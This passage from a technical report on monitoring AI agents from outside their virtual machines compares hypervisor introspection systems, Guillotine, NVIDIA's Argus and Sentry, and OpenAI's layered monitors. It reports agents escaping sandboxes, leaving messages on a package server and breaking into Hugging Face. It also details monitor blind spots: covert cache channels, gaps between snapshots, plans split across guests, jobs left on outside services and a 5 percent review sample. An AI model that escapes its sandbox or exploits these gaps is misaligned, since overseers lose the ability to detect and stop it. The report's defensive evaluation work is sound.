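| Finding the process behind a suspicious connection, median time | Not given | 122 ms |
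| Checking for one of four rootkits, median times | Not given | 131 to 282 ms |
| Handling one write to a watched page | 0.013 ms | 1 to 3 ms, or about 45 ms if the guest gives up the processor while it waits |

Across the ten checks, 00SEVen took 20 percent longer than KVMi on average. Most of the difference came from sending requests over the network. The difference fell to about 2 percent when the owner's software ran on the same computer and the connection wasn't encrypted. 00SEVen doesn't slow the guest when nobody is inspecting it, and its protected layer has only about 13,300 lines of code.

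These times are short enough for regular checks of an agent's guest. Watching pages is much slower. Handling one write took about 0.76 milliseconds even on the same computer, almost 60 times as long as with KVMi, so an owner should watch only pages that seldom change. The prototype also can't yet stop the guest when it reaches a chosen kernel function, so it can't record system calls as DRAKVUF does and can miss short events between two inspections.

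00SEVen reads the guest's main memory and registers, but not the memory of an attached GPU. It also depends on the guest's kernel data, which an agent that controls the kernel can falsify.

Schwarz and Rossow assume that the attacker inside the guest isn't working with the cloud company. If the two cooperated, the hypervisor could delay an inspection and warn the attacker, who could delete evidence before the pause took effect. Long delays might alert the owner, but short ones could look like ordinary network delays. The assumption would fail if an AI agent escaped from its guest and took over the hypervisor, because the agent would then control both the guest and the hypervisor.

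The system also serves only the guest's owner, so a cloud company that suspected a customer of running a dangerous model in a confidential guest would need the customer's cooperation to inspect it.

Schwarz and Rossow built 00SEVen only for AMD. They expected a similar design to work with a planned Intel feature that divides a confidential guest into several parts. They also thought their ideas could apply to Arm's confidential guests, where a trusted software layer controls the second-level page tables.

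### Effects beyond one guest

**Outside services.** An agent can use a single request to start a job that continues without the agent. For example, it could ask a code-hosting site to run a program every night on the site's own computers. The monitor would record the connection, and a proxy that decrypts the traffic could record the request. But the program runs on hardware the operator doesn't control, and it may keep running after the operator deletes the guest.

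This can happen in all three arrangements. The service's own logs are the best record, so an operator should give the agent an account whose activity they can review. When the agent finishes, the operator should check the account for scheduled jobs and new access keys.

With a tools-only guest, some actions don't involve the guest at all. For example, a harness with an email tool can contact the email service directly. A monitor beneath the guest would not record the email, so the operator would have to rely on the harness log.

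Agents in separate guests can also divide a harmful plan among themselves. One might collect the addresses of a bank's customers, another write a letter in the bank's style, and a third register a website with a name similar to the bank's. Each task could be part of legitimate work, so a monitor that examines each guest separately may not raise an alarm.

A monitor has to combine records from many guests to find coordination like the message board on OpenAI's package server. Comparing every pair of guests would soon become impractical, since 1,000 guests form 499,500 pairs. It is easier to group the records by server and file and look for files that one guest uploads and many others download. Harness transcripts can help explain what the files were for.

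Mickens and colleagues suggest that hypervisors for dangerous models should identify themselves whenever they open an encrypted connection, and refuse connections from each other. This could prevent two models from communicating directly, but they could still leave messages on a third computer, as OpenAI's agents did, unless its owner also refused connections from these hypervisors.

**Shared hardware.** Guests on the same computer may share parts of the processor, such as its caches. One guest's work can slightly change the speed of another's, so a guest may learn something about its neighbour by timing its own operations. Two cooperating guests could also use these changes to exchange information without sending a packet or making a system call, so the monitor's records might contain no sign of the exchange.

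These leaks can affect any of the three arrangements if guests share a computer. 00SEVen adds no protection against them beyond what SEV-SNP provides. Mickens and colleagues would run the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, mainly to keep the model from learning about the hypervisor. If leaks between agents are a serious concern, the operator can give each agent its own physical computer. The agents then no longer share a processor, but the other monitors still have to cover the network and outside services.

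## What does it cost to run?

More frequent snapshots and more VM exits would close some of the gaps a hypervisor monitor leaves, but they would also take processor time from the guests. People also have to maintain the monitor, review its alerts and protect the secrets it collects.

*Cloud-ready Hypervisor-based Security*, Bushouse's 2018 dissertation at North Carolina State University, examines why companies still didn't routinely use hypervisor-based security after 15 years and dozens of papers. Bushouse concentrates on three reasons. First, it often slowed guests noticeably, and researchers had seldom tested it on many guests at once. Second, it required low-level programming that was hard to connect to a company's other security software. Third, cloud companies didn't offer it to their customers. Bushouse proposes a system or method to address each problem.

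### Goalkeeper, tested on 100 guests

Goalkeeper runs on Xen and allows only approved programs to run in a guest. It relies on a VM exit each time the guest's kernel changes the CR3 register to switch processes. Researchers had thought this would add too much overhead, because a busy guest switches hundreds of times a second.

Goalkeeper keeps its overhead down by first quickly checking whether a process is new or has changed its memory layout. If neither is true, the guest resumes immediately. Otherwise, Goalkeeper collects details such as the program's path, its parent process and its libraries, and compares them with a rule for that program. If the process breaks the rule, Goalkeeper makes the guest's kernel send it a signal to stop. If that fails, Goalkeeper corrupts the process's memory so that it crashes.

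The quick check took 15.7 microseconds and was enough for 88.4 percent of switches. A full examination took about 1,421 microseconds and was necessary for 9.5 percent. Partial examinations made up the rest. The average cost per switch was therefore:

(0.884 × 15.7) + (0.095 × 1,421) + (0.015 × 175.5) + (0.006 × 488) ≈ 154 microseconds

The full examinations account for 135 of those 154 microseconds, so the cost depends mainly on how often processes start or change.

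Bushouse tested Goalkeeper on 100 Linux desktops running on one server. Each guest switched processes about 253 times a second, so at 154 microseconds per switch the expected slowdown was 3.9 percent. The measured slowdown was 3.1 percent, reasonably close given that the timings came from a separate experiment. Wizard, by comparison, slowed some tasks by up to 25 percent.

Goalkeeper also used about 514 megabytes of memory for all 100 guests and about 5.6 percent of a processor core for each guest. It raised no false alarms and stopped every unauthorized process. These processes used an average of 8.6 milliseconds of processor time before Goalkeeper stopped them.

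These guests started only about three new processes a second, and an agent that compiles a large project may start far more. In another of Bushouse's tests, with 32 new processes a second, delivering the events to Goalkeeper alone added 2.5 to 3.5 percent overhead. However, if an agent spends four-fifths of its run waiting for the model, slowing the guest by 3.1 percent lengthens the whole run by only about 0.6 percent.

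### Arav, tested on one guest at a time

Arav monitors particular programs instead of every process. It puts breakpoints at the start of chosen functions and reads the arguments of each call. Bushouse designed it for virtual routers, guests that direct traffic between networks and often lack the software that ordinary security programs need.

For OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, Arav needed breakpoints on only 21 of about 1,000 functions to record new connections, login attempts and broken connections. Many programs send all their log messages through one function, so a single breakpoint there can capture the whole log.

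Bushouse tested two routers separately by sending a one-gigabyte file through each:

| Router | Speed without Arav | Speed with Arav | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfSense | 14.78 ± 0.07 MB/s | 14.69 ± 0.08 MB/s | 0.57% |
| VyOS | 21.00 ± 0.11 MB/s | 20.87 ± 0.10 MB/s | 0.63% |

The margins of error overlap for both routers, so the real loss could be close to zero. OpenVPN reached a breakpoint only about once a second, and each one paused the guest for 161 microseconds, or 0.016 percent of a second. The pauses therefore explain very little of the reported loss. The test shows that breakpoints slow the guest very little when they are rarely reached, but reaching them often could still slow it considerably.

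### Turning existing security programs into hyperagents

Many companies already have security programs that run inside guests and report to a central server. Bushouse's "hyperagents" are programs of this kind moved to the hypervisor. ("Agent" here means the security program, not an AI.) Staff can keep using a program they already know, and software in the guest can no longer easily switch it off.

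Bushouse demonstrated the method on GRR, a program for investigating many computers remotely:

1. The developer finds the parts of the program that request information from the guest's operating system, and changes them to get it through introspection or from the guest's virtual disk.
2. The developer combines the copies for all the guests on a host into one program.
3. The developer adds features that use the program's access to several guests at once.

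*Hyperagents* (2018), the conference paper on this work, reports that GRR kept 89 percent of its code. The developer also needs an introspection library. Bushouse wrote one in 857 lines, and other programs can reuse it.

With eight or more guests, the hyperagent used roughly 40 percent less memory than separate copies of GRR, but with one guest it used 14 percent more.

Bushouse also added a feature that finds differences between the programs running in different guests. On eight guests it took 4.5 seconds, compared with 22.2 seconds for the original GRR, mainly because the hyperagent compared the programs on the host instead of exchanging thousands of messages with the server. An operator that starts hundreds of agents from the same disk image could use it to find a guest with an altered system program. It would be less useful for programs the agents write themselves, which normally differ.

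The hyperagent slowed a processor benchmark in the guest by 0.3 percent, less than the 0.6 percent for ordinary GRR. But if it had to open the guest's disk first, the benchmark took 19 percent longer. To get an up-to-date view of the disk, the hyperagent attaches a dummy disk to the guest, waits for the guest's kernel to respond, and redirects the kernel to its own function for saving unwritten data. An operator should therefore open the disk once and keep it open.

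### A sizing example for 1,000 guests

Suppose an operator has 1,000 guests with 4 gigabytes of memory each and copies all of it once a minute:

1,000 × 4 GB / 60 seconds ≈ 67 GB per second

Copying about 4,000 GB of memory every minute produces about 5.8 million GB a day. If the operator copies only the memory that has changed, and 1 percent changes each minute, the total falls to about 58,000 GB a day. The 1 percent is an assumption, and a guest that is compiling software could easily exceed it. The hypervisor also copies whole pages, so changing one byte adds 4,096 bytes to the copy.

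In 2016, TLSkex took 2.4 seconds to copy each gigabyte. At that speed, a full copy of each 4-gigabyte guest would take 9.6 seconds, and 160 copies would have to run at once to cover all 1,000 guests every minute.

The monitor then has to search each copy for processes, files and connections. If each search keeps one core busy for 50 milliseconds, near the low end of the times Jain and colleagues found in 2014, the operator needs less than one core for all 1,000 guests. If each search takes three minutes, nearer the high end, the operator needs 3,000 cores.

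Simple checks still take little compute. Schwarz and Rossow measured at most 151 milliseconds per check on ordinary guests in 2024, and at that speed the checks would require about 2.5 cores here. An operator could run them every minute and save thorough searches for guests that look suspicious.

**Tracing system calls.** Now suppose each guest makes 10,000 system calls a second, each call causes two VM exits, and each exit takes 2 microseconds:

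10,000 × 2 × 2 microseconds = 0.04 seconds per second, or 4 percent of one core

For 1,000 guests, this adds up to 40 cores. But 2 microseconds is optimistic, because it allows little time for anything beyond the VM exit itself. The measured times below also include passing the event to a monitoring program. The last two columns give the share of a core that each guest would lose:

| Basis for the estimate | Time per call | 10,000 calls a second | 50 calls a second |
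|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits of 2 microseconds (assumed) | 4 µs | 4% | 0.02% |
| Two of Goalkeeper's quick checks | 31 µs | 31% | 0.2% |
| One breakpoint on Intel, from Dangl and colleagues | 73 µs | 73% | 0.4% |
| One breakpoint on AMD, from Dangl and colleagues | 136 µs | 136% | 0.7% |
| One Arav breakpoint | 161 µs | 161% | 0.8% |

A figure above 100 percent means a guest with one virtual processor couldn't make that many calls. Goalkeeper's checks respond to process switches, so applying them to system calls gives only a rough estimate.

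Recording every call is therefore impractical in a guest this busy, but recording 50 selected calls a second adds less than 1 percent overhead, even with the slowest method in the table. Goalkeeper's approach would need about 56 cores for 1,000 guests if its CPU use keeps growing in proportion to the number of guests, as it did up to 100.

### Keeping the monitor up to date

Kernel updates can break a monitor's structure definitions, but Bushouse had little trouble with this. Goalkeeper worked on two versions of Linux whose kernels were a year apart, because the few structures it used hadn't changed. Monitors that read more of the kernel's data will probably need repairs more often.

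Arav's rules worked on both routers, even though their versions of OpenVPN and Quagga (a program that exchanges routes with other routers) were three to four years apart. Arav still needs debugging information for each new version to find the functions in memory.

The initial preparation took longer. An analyst has to read a program's source code, choose functions and write rules that recognize important events. This took about six hours for OpenVPN and about three for Quagga. Arav missed some attacks in early tests and detected all of them only after Bushouse improved two of the rules.

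Security programs inside guests need maintenance too. Hori and Kourai point out that an outdated one can give attackers a way in. An operator that uses one disk image for all its agents could test a hypervisor monitor once each time the image changes. If every team builds its own images, testing takes much more work.

### Reviewing the alerts

Goalkeeper raised no false alarms partly because Bushouse had automatically generated 7,270 rules, one for each program on the guests. As with Patagonix, this wouldn't work as well for programs that an agent had just compiled.

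Even a very low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. If 1,000 guests each start 3.2 processes a second, as in Goalkeeper's test, they start about 276 million a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one process in a million would raise about 276 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 46 hours, or the full working day of about six people.

An operator would need to observe about three million harmless processes without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a million. The 100 guests in Goalkeeper's test would start that many in about two and a half hours. But the processes would have to be as varied as those of real agents, which is harder to arrange.

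An operator can reduce the work by storing most events without raising an alert and reviewing them only if something else looks wrong. But people may then learn of a problem only after the damage is done.

### Who can read the guest's secrets

The monitor's records can include secrets from the guest. Arav, for example, can record the passwords that people type to connect to OpenVPN, though an operator can turn this off. In the sizing example, the operator would store 58,000 gigabytes of copied memory a day, and anyone who broke into that storage could search the copies for secrets.

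Combining monitors increases the risk. An attacker who takes over a hyperagent could get access to every guest on the host. Bushouse therefore recommends running hyperagents in a separate virtual machine with limited rights, and cites a study in which this added at most 3 percent overhead.

Hori and Kourai object that introspection is "too powerful for clouds to monitor users' VMs". Customers can remove a security program from their own guest, but they can't control what the cloud company reads from outside, and someone at the company could easily steal their secrets. Routine monitoring gives more employees a reason to look and creates copies of the data that someone could steal or misuse later, even if the company could already read ordinary guests through the hypervisor it controls.

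The objection seems weaker when a company monitors its own agents in its own guests. But those agents often work on other people's files, and when the harness runs inside the guest, the guest's memory also contains users' conversations. These users have no more control over the monitoring than a cloud customer does, so the company should tell them about it and limit who can read the records.

Furnace, Bushouse's proposal for clouds, lets customers write introspection programs for their own guests. The cloud company runs each program on the host, in a sandbox that protects the company if the program is malicious or faulty. Bushouse reports that these programs ran up to 300 times faster than under earlier systems of this kind. Cloud companies would still have to choose to offer Furnace, and none of the earlier systems had been successfully adopted.

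Deleting snapshots quickly also limits the exposure. If the operator in the sizing example kept them for only an hour, it would hold about 2,400 gigabytes at a time. But investigators often need older records. OpenAI's agents began leaving files on the package server almost three months before the Hugging Face break-in, and snapshots from that time would already have been deleted. The operator could keep short records of processes and connections for months, but keep full memory copies only of guests that have triggered an alert.

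## What has been built or tested for AI systems?

Most of the measurements so far come from monitors for ordinary computers. Work aimed at AI systems includes a detailed hypervisor design that has not been built and a commercial product that uses a network card to read memory. OpenAI has published the most informative results, but its monitors mainly read what the model writes and calculates, and don't need a hypervisor.

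### Guillotine's separate processor cores

Mickens and colleagues propose Guillotine, a hypervisor for a finished model that answers requests, so it corresponds to model-in-guest. They assume the model may try to learn how its sandbox works in order to escape. An ordinary hypervisor alternates with the guest on the same processor cores and leaves traces in the caches that the guest may be able to measure.

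Guillotine therefore runs the model's software and the hypervisor on separate sets of cores, each with its own memory. Hypervisor cores have a private connection to the model's memory, but model cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so Guillotine doesn't need second-level page tables to protect the hypervisor.

A hypervisor core can halt a model core at any time. It can then:

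- read and change the halted core's registers and the model's memory
- set watchpoints on chosen code or memory addresses
- run the model's software one instruction at a time
- erase the core's caches and other internal state, where the model might hide information
- switch the core off.

Halting the cores keeps the memory from changing while the hypervisor reads it, but it also stops the model from answering requests during an inspection. Mickens and colleagues don't estimate how long an inspection would take.

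The hypervisor also prevents model cores from creating new executable pages or changing existing ones, so that the model can't rewrite its own software. This restriction would be a poor fit for a tools-only guest, where agents constantly compile and run new programs. The model could also get around it if its software included a Python interpreter, which can run a new script without new executable pages.

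### Guillotine's ports and misbehaviour detector

Model cores can't contact any device directly. Requests to network cards and disks go through memory shared with the hypervisor, as GPU requests do, and the hypervisor can record or refuse each one. For each device, the model needs a port, which is the hypervisor's permission to use that device.

The model's software sends a signal to a hypervisor core with each request. The hardware limits how often these signals can arrive, so the model can't paralyse the hypervisor by sending too many.

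The hypervisor passes its observations to a misbehaviour detector, which returns a verdict. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box and don't design or test one. They suggest that it could look for suspicious prompts, remove harmful content from replies, or change or stop a calculation that reaches a dangerous part of the neural network.

This leaves the hardest problem, the semantic gap, unsolved. The hypervisor doesn't need to know how the model's software arranges its memory, so the detector would have to work out what the raw memory contents mean. The detector is also part of the trusted computing base, and the separate cores would be much less useful if the model could fool it.

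If the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can move the model to a stricter isolation level:

| Level | What happens | What investigators can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its permitted ports | Record requests and inspect halted cores |
| 2. Probation | Guillotine restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | The same, with more records |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports but keeps its power | Examine its memory and send it simulated input |
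| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables | Reconnect it later |
| 5. Decapitation | The cables suffer physical damage as well | Replace the cables first |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware | Study only the records stored elsewhere |

Main memory loses its contents without power, so investigators would need to copy it before moving from level 3 to level 4.

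The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. A group of seven administrators can do either, with three votes needed to tighten it and five to relax it. A model would have to manipulate five administrators to get its restrictions relaxed, and also five to stop the others from tightening them. However, the same rules seem to let three mistaken administrators destroy the hardware.

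Mickens and colleagues describe no prototype and give no measurements, and nobody appears to have built Guillotine since. Apple's chips already restrict executable memory in a similar way, and researchers have mathematically proved that some small hypervisors are free of certain errors. But the separate cores and memory connections would require a new processor, and Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They propose that laws require it for the riskiest models and reduce the liability of companies that use it.

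### Reading memory from a network card

DOCA Argus is a product that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField DPU cards and inspects the main memory of the computer that contains the card. According to NVIDIA, Argus identifies the Linux kernel and selects a map of that kernel's data structures. The card then reads small parts of memory through direct memory access, which lets a device read memory without going through the main processor. Argus reconstructs processes, threads and other activity from these bytes, and sends its findings to the company's other security software.

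This is the same basic method as introspection from a hypervisor, so it has the same difficulties with interpretation. NVIDIA calls host memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" and says detection keeps working even if the operating system is compromised. The card may well keep reading, but an attacker who controls the kernel can put false data in the records it reads. The host's operating system also usually configures the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, so the attacker might be able to block the card. NVIDIA doesn't address either problem in its description. It also says Argus covers virtual machines but doesn't explain how the card gets past the hypervisor's second-level page tables.

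Argus looks for unusual behaviour by comparing containers that started from the same image, since these should behave much alike. It checks the hash of each program against a list of expected programs, and also examines command-line arguments, libraries, files and network connections. This approach suits model-serving software, which repeats a few operations, better than it suits an agent's tools, because NVIDIA's examples of suspicious activity include starting the `bash` shell, which a coding agent may do hundreds of times in one task.

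Argus can also help control access to files. Another NVIDIA program, DOCA SNAP, makes the DPU present network storage to the host as a local disk, so file requests pass through the DPU. When a process tries to open a file, a third program, DOCA Vault, uses information from Argus to identify the process, then allows or refuses the request. The DPU couldn't identify the process from the disk request alone. But Argus gets this information from the host's memory, so the identification is only as reliable as the kernel's records.

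### NVIDIA's performance claims

Ozery claims in *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory* that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing "agentless" products, which don't install software on the monitored machine. NVIDIA later repeats the figure, but neither account names the other products or explains what NVIDIA timed. The figure could mean scanning a machine about every 86 seconds instead of once a day, with many processes starting and finishing between scans, or detecting a threat in 0.1 milliseconds instead of 100.

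Ozery also describes Argus as "zero-overhead", while NVIDIA later described it as having "minimal operational overhead". Argus plausibly uses no time on the host's main processor, because it runs on the card. But the operator has to buy and power the card, and Argus's reads compete with other programs for access to memory. Neither account compares a model's speed with Argus on and off, which would show how much these reads slow the model.

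The claim that Argus eliminates false positives is harder to believe. Ozery explains that Argus focuses on well-known threat actors, which could reduce false alarms but could also make it miss unfamiliar behaviour. An agent that goes beyond its task may not behave like any known group of hackers.

NVIDIA announced a broader system, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes its two main parts:

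- OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes. It restricts files and processes through the kernel, and a supervisor for each sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy. It also manages the agent's credentials and records its actions. Salesforce has connected it to Slack, so that people can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions.
- Sentry is an optional watchdog that runs on a BlueField-4 DPU. It monitors the agent from outside the agent's software environment and can quarantine or stop it.

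OpenShell's controls on files and processes rely on the kernel, so they are closer to in-guest monitoring. Sentry is closer to an out-of-guest monitor.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can act within milliseconds. That may be realistic for a simple rule, such as blocking a connection to a forbidden address. It can take much longer to detect that a permitted action was wrong, such as an agent uploading a private file to an approved site. The claim therefore means little unless readers know what kind of misbehaviour Sentry detected and when NVIDIA started timing.

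More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform, but this doesn't show how well its detection works. No independent test of Argus, OpenShell or Sentry appears to be public.

### OpenAI's virtual machines and monitors

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how it isolates and monitors its agents. In August 2026 it announced stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. In November OpenAI listed its layers of isolation as sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries.

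The virtual machines are there to contain the agents. OpenAI's published monitoring results come from a separate system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides into four layers. OpenAI uses inexpensive checks first and spends more computing power on suspicious cases:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's activations | Small classifiers flag possible problems |
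| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | A language model looks for deception or unauthorized actions |
| 2. Investigating agents | The agent's full history | They reconstruct what happened and can run code to check evidence |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, network logs and other system data | It decides whether to alert a person |

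OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. It's still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the sample is drawn separately for each exchange with the model, and an agent misbehaves in *n* exchanges that the probes miss, the probability that the reviewer receives at least one is:

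1 − 0.95ⁿ

The sample has a 5 percent chance of including a single harmful exchange and about a 51 percent chance of including at least one of 14. It is therefore much more likely to include evidence of repeated misbehaviour than of a single harmful act, and the reviewer still has to recognize the problem.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models and internal Codex traffic directly to the reviewer, bypassing the probes. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) The reviewer checks both at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to make room for more text. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

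The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead of safety monitoring at 20 percent of computing during development. Goalkeeper's overhead was a few percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's monitors run additional AI models, while Goalkeeper took processor time from ordinary desktops.

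Layer 3 comes closest to out-of-guest monitoring because it uses network logs. But OpenAI hasn't said that any of the layer's data comes from a hypervisor, and the layer is used to investigate cases that earlier layers flagged as suspicious.

### The replay and the September case

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the agents.

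This is good evidence that the original gap in coverage mattered, since OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on those cybersecurity tests. It's weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what the agents had done, and nobody has published an independent check of the replay. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour in response to a new monitor. Even an early alert helps only if people act on it. In June, responders had found agents using the package server as a message board, but the tests continued.

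The September case is more convincing because it happened during real work. A model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

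One successful case doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases the monitors missed. OpenAI also hasn't published a false-alarm rate alongside these two results.

Both results concern monitors that examine the model's activations, reasoning and tool use, so they don't show that a hypervisor monitor would have done as well. A packet monitor might have caught the September case, since a successful lookup of an outside website is suspicious in an offline environment whatever the agent's reasons. It would have been less useful against the messages on the package server.

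### Stopping the model and stopping the guest

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which lets a monitor stop a research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identification number and sends it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ended the job, Control Room refuses further requests. All requests are also refused if Control Room itself fails.

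A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after being told to stop, because the software caches earlier permissions to handle the large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. In the September case, though, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began the review, so faster detection and review would have saved more time than a faster stop.

Control Room works where the model runs, so an agent with root access in a guest that contains only its tools can't switch it off from there. But stopping the model doesn't stop programs the agent has already started, such as a script copying files to another computer. The hypervisor could pause the guest and preserve its memory for investigators, so an operator would benefit from having the same alarm stop the model and pause the guest.

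### What a proper test would need

No one appears to have published a detection rate, delay or false-alarm rate for an out-of-guest monitor watching AI agents. The closest results concern known rootkits or desktops running predictable programs. Neither shows how well a monitor can distinguish an agent's harmful actions from its ordinary work.

A useful test would give agents realistic tasks, such as fixing software, installing packages and analysing data, and would give some of them root access. Researchers would also stage harmful actions, for example by secretly instructing an agent to copy a private key, install a scheduled job or hide a process. They would need a separate record of what happened, such as a log from the server that received the stolen key. Otherwise they might mistake an incident that the monitor missed for harmless work.

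The researchers should fix the monitor's rules before choosing the harmful actions in the final test. At least some agents should know about the monitor and try to evade it. The researchers should also test each arrangement separately, because a monitor that works well when the harness runs in the guest may rely on a conversation that a tools-only guest doesn't contain.

**Comparing monitors on the same runs.** The most useful question for an operator is how much a hypervisor monitor adds to a transcript monitor. Suppose researchers stage 200 incidents and record each with both:

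| | Hypervisor monitor detects it | Hypervisor monitor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor detects it | 100 | 50 |
| Transcript monitor misses it | 20 | 30 |

In this invented example, the transcript monitor detects 150 incidents and the hypervisor monitor detects 120. Only 20 of the hypervisor monitor's detections are incidents the transcript monitor missed. That is 10 percent of all incidents, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Those 20 could overstate the hypervisor monitor's value if it also adds many false alarms. The researchers should therefore make the transcript monitor more sensitive until it produces as many false alarms as the two monitors together, and see how many of the 20 it then detects.

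A small test can't establish a high detection rate. If a monitor detects all of 30 independent incidents, the lowest true rate *r* that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level satisfies:

r³⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.905

The monitor could therefore still miss nearly one incident in ten.

Researchers need a separate test on harmless work to measure false alarms. To show that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours of guest time, they would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

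Researchers should measure the time from the first harmful action to the alert, and the time until the agent and its programs stop. They should also record whether the alert came before the damage. An alert after one second would be too late to stop the theft of a small password file but early enough to interrupt the theft of a large model's weights. Researchers would also need to measure how much the monitor slows the guest and how much time people spend on each alert, because a monitor that detects everything may still be impractical to run.

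Test tasks should be realistic because agents may behave differently if they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the test itself, and finds that they respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI also expects more capable models to notice artificial details that earlier ones missed. Researchers can ensure that a harmful action happens by explicitly telling an agent to misbehave, but that agent may act less carefully than one trying to hide. Researchers should therefore include incidents from real work when they have them.

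To replay those incidents for a hypervisor monitor, the operator would need to have saved the guest's memory, system calls, packets and disk writes, with accurate times, not just a transcript. Even then, the replay could test only how the monitor interprets the data. Researchers would still need live guests to find out whether an agent could disrupt data collection or hide between snapshots.
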